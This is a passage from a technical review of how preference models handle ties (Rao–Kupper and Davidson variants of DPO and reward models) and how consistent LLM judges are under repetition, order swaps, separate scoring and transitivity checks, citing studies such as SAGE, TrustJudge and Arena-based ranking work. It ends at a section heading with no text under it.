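In many preference datasets, annotators could not choose a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out how this affects a reward model. They assume that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and pick a winner at random whenever they would have called a tie. With θ at 3 and a true gap of 1, the better completion wins 48% of comparisons outright, plus half of the 42% that would have been ties, or about 68% in total. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these verdicts gives a gap of 0.77 instead of 1.

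Liu and colleagues prove that the learned gap is always smaller than the true one, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). For θ = 3, that limit is 0.51. The learned gap still grows with the true gap, so the distortion doesn't change which completion scores higher. The distortion matters when training uses the size of the reward, as reinforcement learning does.

The result assumes that annotators without a tie button pick at random when they would have called a tie. In Rao and Kupper's account, however, the judge perceives some gap even when it is below the threshold. If annotators choose according to that perceived gap, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there is no shrinkage. Real annotators probably fall between these two cases.

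Liu and colleagues also propose a correction, which solves their equation for the true gap at each training step. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset of 160,000 conversations, which has no ties. A model with 160 million parameters predicted 53.3% of preferences correctly after ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version's responses to those of ordinary DPO in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The gains are modest, and θ = 5 is an extreme setting at which two equal completions would tie 67% of the time.

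### Tied pairs in DPO

The original version of DPO does not allow for ties. In September 2024, Chen and colleagues replaced its Bradley–Terry formula with each of the two tie models in turn. The loss is the negative logarithm of the win probability for a pair with a winner, and of the tie probability for a tied pair. The table shows how the loss on a tied pair grows as the gap between the two scores widens.

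| Score gap | Half win | Davidson, ν = 1 | Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.21 | 2.17 |

All three losses pull the gap towards zero, Rao and Kupper's the hardest.

The experiments covered Chinese–English and French–English translation and the summarization of online posts. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure, scored each against a human translation. The best and worst versions became a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores became a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. There were about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and about 800 for French. For summaries, the researchers trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each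 prompt as a tie.

They first used the tied pairs in ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly better text as the winner. The resulting models did worse on all three tasks than models trained on the clear pairs alone. This supports discarding ties when the alternative is to treat them as wins.

The two tie-aware versions avoided the loss. They reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, which grows as one model's outputs drift from another's. This is an improvement because developers generally want to limit that drift.

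In DPO, a tied pair limits drift because each completion's score depends on how much more likely that completion has become since training started. At the start, the gap between the two scores is zero, so the loss on a tied pair is already at its minimum. The pair has no effect until training on other pairs opens a gap, and then it pushes the gap back toward zero.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could correctly classify pairs as ties or wins, using 3,980 new pairs of each kind. A pair counts as a tie if a tie is the most likely outcome under the tie model. This means a score gap below 1.39 for Davidson's model and below 0.85 for Rao and Kupper's. The table gives the results for the most accurate setting of β.

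| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Using Davidson's model to classify* | | | |
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties labelled as wins | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
| Davidson DPO, with ties | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |
| *Using Rao and Kupper's model to classify* | | | |
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
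| Ordinary DPO, ties labelled as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

Discarding ties made the model overconfident about tied pairs, a problem that the quality scores do not show. The model trained only on clear pairs gave tied pairs gaps that averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13. For most tied pairs, it gave one translation a probability close to 1 of being better, and it favored the first translation about as often as the second. After training with Rao and Kupper's model, the standard deviation was 1.3.

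The study leaves open whether a tie model beats half wins. Its main experiments compared the Davidson version with ordinary DPO that treats tied pairs as wins, which is a weak baseline. By the two-comparison interpretation, Davidson's loss at ν = 1 is twice the half-win loss on half the gap, apart from a constant. Halving the gap in DPO is the same as halving β, so the Davidson version is ordinary DPO with half wins and half the β, and its success is also evidence for half wins.

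### Ties that language models labelled

Guo and colleagues published a similar method two months later, also based on Rao and Kupper's threshold. They trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 had given both completions the same quality score. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO, both on 1,500 new pairs without ties and on RewardBench.

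It also beat DPO when the training data had no ties. In that case the two methods differ only in the threshold, which the loss subtracts from the score gap, so the preferred completion needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from requiring a wider margin. Guo and colleagues suggest that the margin makes training less sensitive to noisy labels.

Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether the responses in each pair in Anthropic's dataset were equally good. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as ties, about 0.5% of the total, and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553, about 2%. Arena's voters call ties many times as often. These rates are also low for the training setting of θ = 5, which would suit data in which ties are common.

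Because the ties were so rare, the researchers trained on smaller sets with different shares of them. Tie-aware DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when every pair was a tie. This confirms that treating ties as wins does harm, but it is weak evidence about what a model can learn from ties. If training starts from the reference model, as it normally does in DPO, tie-aware training on nothing but ties should leave the model unchanged. The all-tie comparison is then between the starting model and one that DPO has trained on nearly arbitrary winners.

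Liu et al. and Chen et al. both list the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. In 2024 they knew of no substantial preference dataset that had them, and annotation guidelines often told people to choose a winner. The Arena votes that Tang et al. analysed in 2025 do record human ties on individual pairs of completions, so the lack of data is now less of an obstacle. It would be useful to train two models on the same votes, one with ties counted as half wins and the other with a tie model, and have people judge the results.

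### A separate threshold for each pair of models

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,374,996 human votes from Arena on 129 models, and 20.4% of those votes were ties. If all the models were equally strong, Rao and Kupper's θ would have to be about 1.5 to produce that share. Because the models differ in strength, θ would have to be slightly higher. The DPO experiments used a far higher value, 3.

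Ameli and colleagues found that one threshold for all pairs predicts ties poorly. Two models that give similar answers might tie often, while two that are equally good but write in different styles might seldom tie. But the votes cover 3,455 different pairs of models, and a free threshold for each would need as many parameters. Their factored tie model builds the thresholds from numbers that belong to the individual models. In its simplest form, the threshold for A and B is

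αAB = gA·φB + gB·φA

The method learns each number g from the votes, while each φ is a constant set in advance from a cosine function. If φ were 1 for every model, g would be a model's own tendency to tie, and a pair's threshold would be the sum of the two models' tendencies. With more factors, each model gets several such numbers and the thresholds can follow more complicated patterns. The researchers also considered multiplying the two models' contributions, but then one low number could nearly remove a pair's threshold.

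They fitted each version to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest. The tie error below is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of ties for a pair of models, with more weight on pairs that have many votes. The last column measures how far the predicted shares of wins, losses and ties are from the actual shares, and counts every pair equally. Lower is better for both.

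| Rao–Kupper version | Tie parameters | Tie error, held-out data | Error in shares, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pairs | 1 | 67.4 | 3.16 |
| 1 factor | 129 | 74.3 | 3.31 |
| 10 factors | 1,290 | 32.1 | 3.17 |
| 20 factors | 2,580 | 66.4 | 4.14 |

On data not used for fitting, ten factors cut the tie error by about half. With 20, nearly all of that improvement disappears because the model fits noise in the votes. On the data used for fitting, the error kept falling, from 103.5 with one threshold to 16.8 with 20 factors. The paper also reports a reduction of two orders of magnitude, which is much larger than these pair-by-pair figures show and may refer to a different measure.

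The gain from ten factors must come mostly from pairs with many votes, because the ten-factor version is no better than a single threshold when every pair counts equally. The factored version of Davidson's model does somewhat better by this equal-weight measure, which falls from 3.28 with one parameter to 2.76 with one factor and 2.95 with ten.

Ameli and colleagues compared 12 of their 30 statistical models in detail and found that the rankings changed little. The top chatbots kept stable positions, while lower-ranked ones moved more. Whether a model allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances affected the order more than how it treated ties. The factored model is worth considering for predicting how often two chatbots will tie, but a leaderboard probably doesn't need it.

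### Ties as the middle of a scale

Some annotators also say how much better the preferred completion is, so a tie is one level on a longer scale. Afsharrad and colleagues extend the threshold idea to such scales. If the levels are much worse, slightly worse, about equal, slightly better and much better, four thresholds divide the perceived gap into five ranges, one per level. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a true gap of 1 in A's favour, the probabilities from "A is much worse" to "A is much better" are 2%, 10%, 38%, 38% and 12%. With three levels and symmetric thresholds, this is Rao and Kupper's model.

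Earlier methods handled such scales with hand-picked numbers. Llama 2's developers tried requiring a score lead of 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The developers of HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. A multiplier of 0 for ties would have the same effect as discarding them.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the reward model. If the reward model can put every training pair in the right range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps every pair in its range and lowers the loss, so training could increase them forever. The researchers add a penalty to prevent this. Their reward models did as well as the hand-tuned methods or better across chat, reasoning and safety tests. On new data, the predicted level was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time,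 though this counts a prediction of "about equal" as correct even when the annotator chose the level next to it.

The middle level, like a plain tie button, does not distinguish pairs that seem equal from pairs the annotator is unsure about, or two good completions from two bad ones.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a different approach that could separate good pairs from bad ones. Its reward model gives each completion a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that A's rating is higher. Suppose A gets a 2 or a 3 with equal probability, and B a 1 or a 2. Then A's rating is higher 75% of the time, and the ratings are equal the other 25%. That 25% would be a natural estimate of the probability of a tie, but the training data contain only wins, so the loss penalizes equal ratings, which lowers their probability.

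An optional step uses labels of good, normal or bad for individual completions, and trains the model to keep its ratings in the matching part of the scale. Two bad completions, for example, would then both get low ratings. The labels barely changed how accurately the model picked the better completion. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the average over four benchmarks went from 74.2 to 73.9. The labels' main benefit would therefore be to show whether either completion is good enough to use.

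## Whether the same pair gets the same verdict twice

A developer can test a verdict by asking for it again, even without knowing which completion is better. If a judge preferred the earnest goldfish poem to the playful one, the developer can repeat the prompt, swap the poems' order, or have the judge score each poem separately. A judge with a settled preference should favour the same poem each time.

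### Repeating the same comparison

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an identical prompt can produce a different verdict. Yagubyan measured this in the stress test, where two OpenAI models judged each of 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on roughly 30% of pairs, and departed from its usual verdict more than a fifth of the time on another 28%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up in only 44% of trials, which is less than half because the judge could also call a tie. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so position may explain some of the changes.

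Two runs of a judge on the same pair disagree with each other more often than either departs from the judge's usual verdict. If the judge picks A with probability p and B otherwise, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If it departs from its usual verdict 13.6% of the time, the two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.864 × 0.136, or about 23.5%.

Developers can repeat the comparison and take a majority vote. Yagubyan found that 11 trials were enough, on average, to match the 50-trial majority 95% of the time, and that the least stable questions needed 15. Voting helps least on the closest pairs. A majority of 11 trials favours A about 99% of the time if the judge picks A in 80% of single trials, but only 75% of the time if the judge picks A in 60% of them.

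Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose its most likely word each time, which removes most of the randomness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way and collected about 541,000 verdicts. For the 16 judges they tested repeatedly, reliability across identical runs, where 1 means perfect repetition, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs with objectively correct answers.

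Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 21 judges, scoring 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias. Repeating a comparison can't reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way.

### Position bias and order swaps

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first completion's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Claude Opus 4.6 0.004, GPT-5.4 0.083, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192. Newer models were not always less biased. The researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better in normal use.

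A low score on this measure doesn't mean that a judge is stable, because changes towards the first completion can cancel changes towards the second. In the experiment by Brocai and Becker, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini changed their choice about equally often on the school texts. When they did, nano had picked the first text both times in 61% of cases, and mini in 97%. On student essays, however, mini almost always picked the second text when it was inconsistent. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the task, so a correction estimated on one task may make the bias worse on another.

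*Who Judges Matters* (2026) offers a way to tell noise from position bias. If a judge responds only to content, with some noise, its choice changes after a swap with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. If the judge ignores content and picks the first completion with probability q, its choice of text changes whenever it picks the same position twice:

P(change) = q² + (1 − q)²

The study's Gemma judge changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs, which is what the formula gives if it picked the first completion 88% of the time. The Llama and Qwen judges changed theirs on 47.3% and 42.1%, which could be noise, mild bias or both. Noise alone can produce changes on up to 50% of pairs when ties aren't allowed, and up to 67% when a tie is a third possible answer.

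How often judges change their verdicts depends heavily on the pairs. Norman and colleagues found a median rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench, the harder set. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, found an average rate of 31.4% across eight judges and 24.4% for the best judge. It counted a change between a win and a tie as an error. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the older GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times for 78.7% of pairs in one dataset of long texts.

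Within a dataset, swapping the order changes the verdict most often on pairs the judge rates as close. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), three models compared finance questions and rated how large each difference was. On a sample of 20,000 pairs, swapping the order changed their combined verdict for 28% of pairs with the smallest margin, 11% with the middle one and 2% with the largest. Overall, the combined verdict changed for 7% of pairs, compared with 11% to 21% for the individual models.

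### What the remedies do

Suppose again that the judge adds a bonus b to whichever completion comes first, and that A's score is d higher than B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that A wins are then

d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second.

The average of the results from the two orders is the preference, d, and half their difference is the position bias, b. A single order gives only the sum of d and b, so a strong preference looks the same as a strong bias. *BayesJudge* (Zhang et al.) uses this argument to prove that two orders can separate them.

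In practice, most developers average the verdicts or the probabilities, not the log-odds. The table shows how that works.

| Score gap d | Bonus b | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 50% |

Averaging removes the advantage of coming first in every row. But in the last two rows, position decides almost every verdict, and a slight preference for A gives almost the same average as no preference.

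The same thing happens when a developer compares two models. Suppose a judge compares them on 100 prompts. It prefers model A's completion on 40 prompts and model B's on 20, regardless of the order in which they appear. On the other 40, it picks whichever completion comes first.

| Procedure | Model A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A's completion always first | 80% |
| A's completion always second | 40% |
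| Random order, one verdict per prompt | about 60%, give or take 3 points |
| Both orders, averaged | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreement counted as a tie | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 67% |

The 60% is fair to both models, but it doesn't show which model did better on the 40 prompts where position decided the verdict. If A's completions were slightly better on all 40, a more sensitive judge would put A's win rate at 80%.

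If the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, averaging the two verdicts and calling the pair a tie both give A half a win. The methods differ when the judge prefers A in one order and calls a tie in the other. Averaging then gives A 0.75 of a win, while requiring A to win in both orders makes the pair a tie and gives it 0.5. The stricter rule can also produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts ended up as ties.

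Randomizing the order takes one verdict per prompt instead of the two needed to judge both orders. It doesn't make any single verdict more reliable, but it stops position bias from systematically favouring one model. In this example, 200 verdicts give a standard error of 3.7 points when used to judge 100 prompts in both orders, and 3.5 points when used to judge 200 prompts once each in random order. New prompts are about as useful as order swaps for comparing two models. Swaps are more useful for training, where each verdict becomes a label, because they identify pairs whose verdict depends on position.

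Developers can also estimate the bonus from all the comparisons together, as part of the Bradley–Terry model. *DIAL* (2026) builds on this idea, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver.

These remedies don't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 18 judges on 1,850 pairs and found that averaging the probabilities from both orders significantly improved accuracy for only one judge, Gemini 3 Flash. It often changed its verdict while confident, and it gained 6.1 points on a set of difficult pairs.

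### SAGE: six completions of each prompt

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built SAGE, a test of judges that needs no human labels. It has 650 prompts from RewardBench 2, a collection of evaluation problems, and WildChat, a log of real conversations. Each prompt has six completions, which make 15 pairs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, explains its reasoning, and answers A, B or tie. A full run produces 19,500 verdicts.

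In the easy set, the completions came from six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the hard set, all six completions came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first measure, pair instability, is the share of pairs that get different results in the two presentation orders, including a win in one and a tie in the other. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that must change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If the judge prefers A to B in one presentation order and B to A in the other, at least one verdict must change. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both presentation orders, pair instability is zero, but two verdicts must change, because one of the three pairs has to be reversed in both. Intransitive ties also count as errors.

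The researchers tested 13 models, including these:

| Judge | Instability, easy | Verdicts to change, easy | Instability, hard | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 1.33 | 0.269 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 1.49 | 0.331 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 2.16 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 2.50 | 0.502 | 7.87 |
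| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 3.41 | 0.573 | 8.87 |

Average instability across the 13 judges rose from 0.15 on the easy set to 0.41 on the hard one. The paper's abstract reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the figure for GPT-5-Chat was 44%.

The second measure adds little to the first. It counts verdicts in both orders, so every unstable pair adds at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, unstable pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per prompt (15 pairs × 0.250), which leaves only about 0.33 for contradictions between different pairs.

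If a pair has a right answer and two verdicts on it conflict, at least one verdict is wrong, so instability also sets a minimum error rate. For GPT-5-Chat on the hard set, that minimum is 22% of verdicts, provided that the pairs have right answers. On the prompts with known answers, judges with higher instability made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The 13 judges differ greatly in general ability, which probably explains part of this correlation.

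Random word choice seems to cause little of the instability. For Qwen3-4B, hard-set instability stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. If chance were the main cause, instability should have increased with temperature. Most of the verdict changes must therefore come from the swap itself.

Feng and colleagues propose another cause, situational preference, in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had judges write criteria once for each prompt and use them for all 15 pairs. Pair instability fell by 16.1% and the number of verdicts to change fell by 11.0%. Written criteria therefore help, but the results only weakly support the explanation. If shifting criteria were the main problem, contradictions between pairs should have fallen more than contradictions within a pair. Instead, the number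 of verdicts to change fell less than pair instability, although it consists mostly of the same order changes.

Other remedies had mixed results. On the hard set, a panel of three strong judges had an instability of 0.245, only slightly below its best member's 0.250. Specialized training as a judge lowered the instability of a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 0.815 to 0.528. Asking for a verdict without an explanation raised Qwen3-30B's instability from 0.413 to 0.649 but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 0.467 to 0.349.

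### Why the hard set resembles training

Leaderboards and the easy set both compare outputs from different models. In training, the completions for a prompt usually come from the same model, as they did in Writing-Zero and in the DPO runs by Shi and colleagues. The same is true of best-of-N sampling. These completions tend to be similar in quality, so the order in which they are shown is more likely to decide the verdict.

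The difficulty doesn't depend on Gemini's writing style. When Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write the completions instead, instability for the Qwen3-4B judge was 0.386, compared with 0.388 for Gemini's completions.

The hard set probably overstates the problem for some training methods. Many developers train only on the best and worst of several completions, which differ more than a typical pair. But the developer has to find those two first, often with the same judge.

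### Separate scores that contradict direct comparisons

Feng and colleagues also had judges score each completion twice, and checked whether the completion with the higher average won the direct comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, this happened in 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest judge under order swaps, the figures were 68.5% and 32.5%. The researchers suggest that judges have a poorly calibrated internal scale. Coarse scores may also contribute, since neither completion has the higher score when the two tie.

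*TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, focuses on this second cause. On a five-point scale, a slightly better completion and a slightly worse one may both get a 3. If the judge then prefers one of them in a direct comparison, the study counts this as a conflict between the scores and the comparison. It also counts cases where the lower-scored completion wins or where completions with different scores tie.

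The remedy is to average the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. In one example, a judge gave a travel post a 62% chance of a 3 and a 38% chance of a 4. Ordinary scoring would most likely record a 3, but the weighted average is 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 4 = 3.38. A post with a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4 would average 3.10, so the two would no longer tie. TrustJudge has the judge mark out of 100, averages the marks in this way and converts the result back to the original scale.

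For direct comparisons, TrustJudge adds each outcome's probability across both orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and a tie 10% in the first order, and A 35%, B 55% and a tie 10% in the second. The usual rule records a tie because the verdicts conflict. TrustJudge picks A because the totals are 95% for A, 85% for B and 20% for a tie.

The researchers used prompts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and 10,800 pairs for the comparison with scores. G-Eval, which appears in the table, is an earlier method that also uses the probabilities of the marks. All figures in the table are percentages.

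| Judge | Conflicts, ordinary marks | Conflicts, G-Eval | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Correct verdicts, usual tie rule | Correct verdicts, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

G-Eval also uses probabilities and reduces conflicts by nearly as much, so most of the reduction comes from using probabilities at all. Some of the gain in correct verdicts comes simply from having fewer ties. A tie counts as wrong when the reference verdict is a win for one output, so even breaking ties at random would raise the score.

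With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, TrustJudge reduced the share of five-completion groups that contained a transitivity violation from 15.2% to 4.4%. Some of this improvement is also automatic, because TrustJudge produces fewer ties and ties caused most of the violations.

Using the finer scores to choose training pairs for DPO also helped. On AlpacaEval, a Llama model's win rate rose from 20.9% with five-point scores to 24.2% with the finer ones, and a Qwen model's rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. Correcting for length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, so more than half of the improvement may reflect longer answers.

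TrustJudge only works if the developer can see the judge's probabilities, and Norman and colleagues note that most of the providers they tested don't reveal them. Scoring completions separately still leaves some position effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can affect which score the judge picks.

### How often people agree

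Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge completions of 50 SAGE prompts. Pair instability was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, where each comparison took 10.4 minutes on average. An average of 6.52 verdicts per hard prompt would have had to change to form a consistent ranking.

The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the students' figures combine position effects with ordinary differences of opinion and don't show that individual students changed their minds. Each language model, by contrast, judged both orders itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.250 on the hard set means that its verdicts on the two orders matched more often than the verdicts of two different students did, which is a fairly low standard for consistency.

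*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own verdicts. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first preference had been slight, they repeated it 58.6% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, though this covers only 29 comparisons. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

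Agreement between different people varies with the task and with the treatment of ties. The best-known figures are from the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. As *MindTailor* (2026) reports them, two people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without. More recent studies are in the same range:

- *TaP* (2025) found agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs, above the 60% to 75% that it describes as usual.
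- For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts.
- In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and all agreed on 39.2% of samples. The paper compares this with 6.25% for random guessing, but that assumes all four labels are equally common. If annotators mostly used two of them, chance agreement would be closer to 25%.

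Ties also affect how closely judges appear to agree with people. Norman and colleagues report that the best judges matched about 85% of human verdicts on MT-Bench but had a Cohen's κ of only about 0.5. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, as they suggest, because at the one-third rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them. At the same chance rate, a κ of 0.5 would correspond to about 67% agreement, which is close to the older figure for two people with ties included.

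A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If 83% of experts prefer one report in every pair, two experts will agree about 72% of the time, but a judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with a given expert 83% of the time. Researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as the highest accuracy a judge can reach, as the study of research reports does with its 71.4%. The limit is that low only if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

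## Whether verdicts on different pairs fit one order

To find a cycle, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a developer has to look at the verdicts among three or more completions. Repeating a comparison or swapping the order of a pair can't reveal one. The developer also needs to know how many cycles chance alone would produce.

### Cycles that arise by chance

Suppose a judge flips a coin for each pair and never calls a tie. Three completions make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely sets of verdicts. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so a triple has a 25% chance of forming a cycle. Four completions make six pairs and 2⁶ = 64 sets of verdicts. Of these, 4! = 24 match a ranking, and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain at least one cycle. The cycle rate for sets of four therefore can't be compared directly with the rate for triples.

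Now suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the judge gets each pair wrong independently with probability e. A cycle can arise in two ways. The judge may be wrong only about A and C, which has probability e(1 − e)², or wrong about both A–B and B–C but right about A–C, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these give

P(cycle) = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

| Error rate e | Triples with a wrong verdict | Triples with a cycle | Sets of four with a cycle |
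|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% | 9% | 25% |
| 20% | 49% | 16% | 43% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 88% | 25% | 63% |

At an error rate of 10%, 27% of triples contain a wrong verdict but only 9% contain a cycle, so most triples with a wrong verdict have no cycle. For example, if the correct order is A, B, C and the judge is wrong only about A and B, its verdicts fit the incorrect order B, A, C.

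Real judges make more errors on close pairs, so the same judge will produce far more cycles on similar completions than on very different ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cycle rate for three completions is 25% when they are equally good, 13% when each is 1 point above the next, 2.8% when the gap is 2 points and 0.4% when it is 3 points.

There is a quick way to count cycles, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one completion beats the other two. A completion with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so for n completions without ties

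number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all completions

Four completions form four triples. If the completions have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, there are 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 cycles. If they have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, there are 4 − (1 + 1) = 2 cycles, the most possible with four completions.

A judge that always prefers the longer text produces no cycles, so the absence of cycles doesn't show that the verdicts are good. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used the Kendall–Smith count on models that ranked people for homelessness services and emergency care, and they warn that it can't detect a consistent bias. They also describe a method that puts the candidates in a random order and answers every comparison from that order. Each run is free of cycles, but the rankings from different runs are unrelated. In their experiments, Llama had the fewest cycles of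 three models, while Qwen's rankings changed least from run to run.

### Two older judges on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, break transitivity on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judges compared the completions of three models at a time, twice in each order. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

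GPT-4 Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 21% to 23%. These figures include intransitive ties, which a judge with a threshold for ties will produce even if it never makes a mistake. Another set of results omits the tie range, so almost all the violations it counts are cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, cycles |
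|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One well ahead of two similar ones | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two similar ones well ahead of a third | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similar, as it would if it mainly made errors on close pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no clear pattern of this kind. It also produced about as few cycles as GPT-4 Turbo, although position affected at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. Fixed biases such as a preference for length don't produce cycles, and Xu and colleagues suggest that such biases decided GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences once they had averaged out position.

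Most of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles also occurred on prompts where position affected its preference. With three similar models, swapping the order never changed its preference on 217 prompts, and only one of these had a cycle. The other 588 prompts had 22 cycles. The researchers conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and that the judge's criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors when completions are close in quality, though one prompt is weak evidence for this.

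Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to position but also less transitive. The number of prompts unaffected by position rose from 217 to 301, while the number with a cycle rose from 23 to 47, possibly because reasoning makes each verdict nearly certain. If the two orders then give opposite verdicts, the average is almost exactly 50%, and a trivial difference determines the winner.

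### Rankings that change with the opponent

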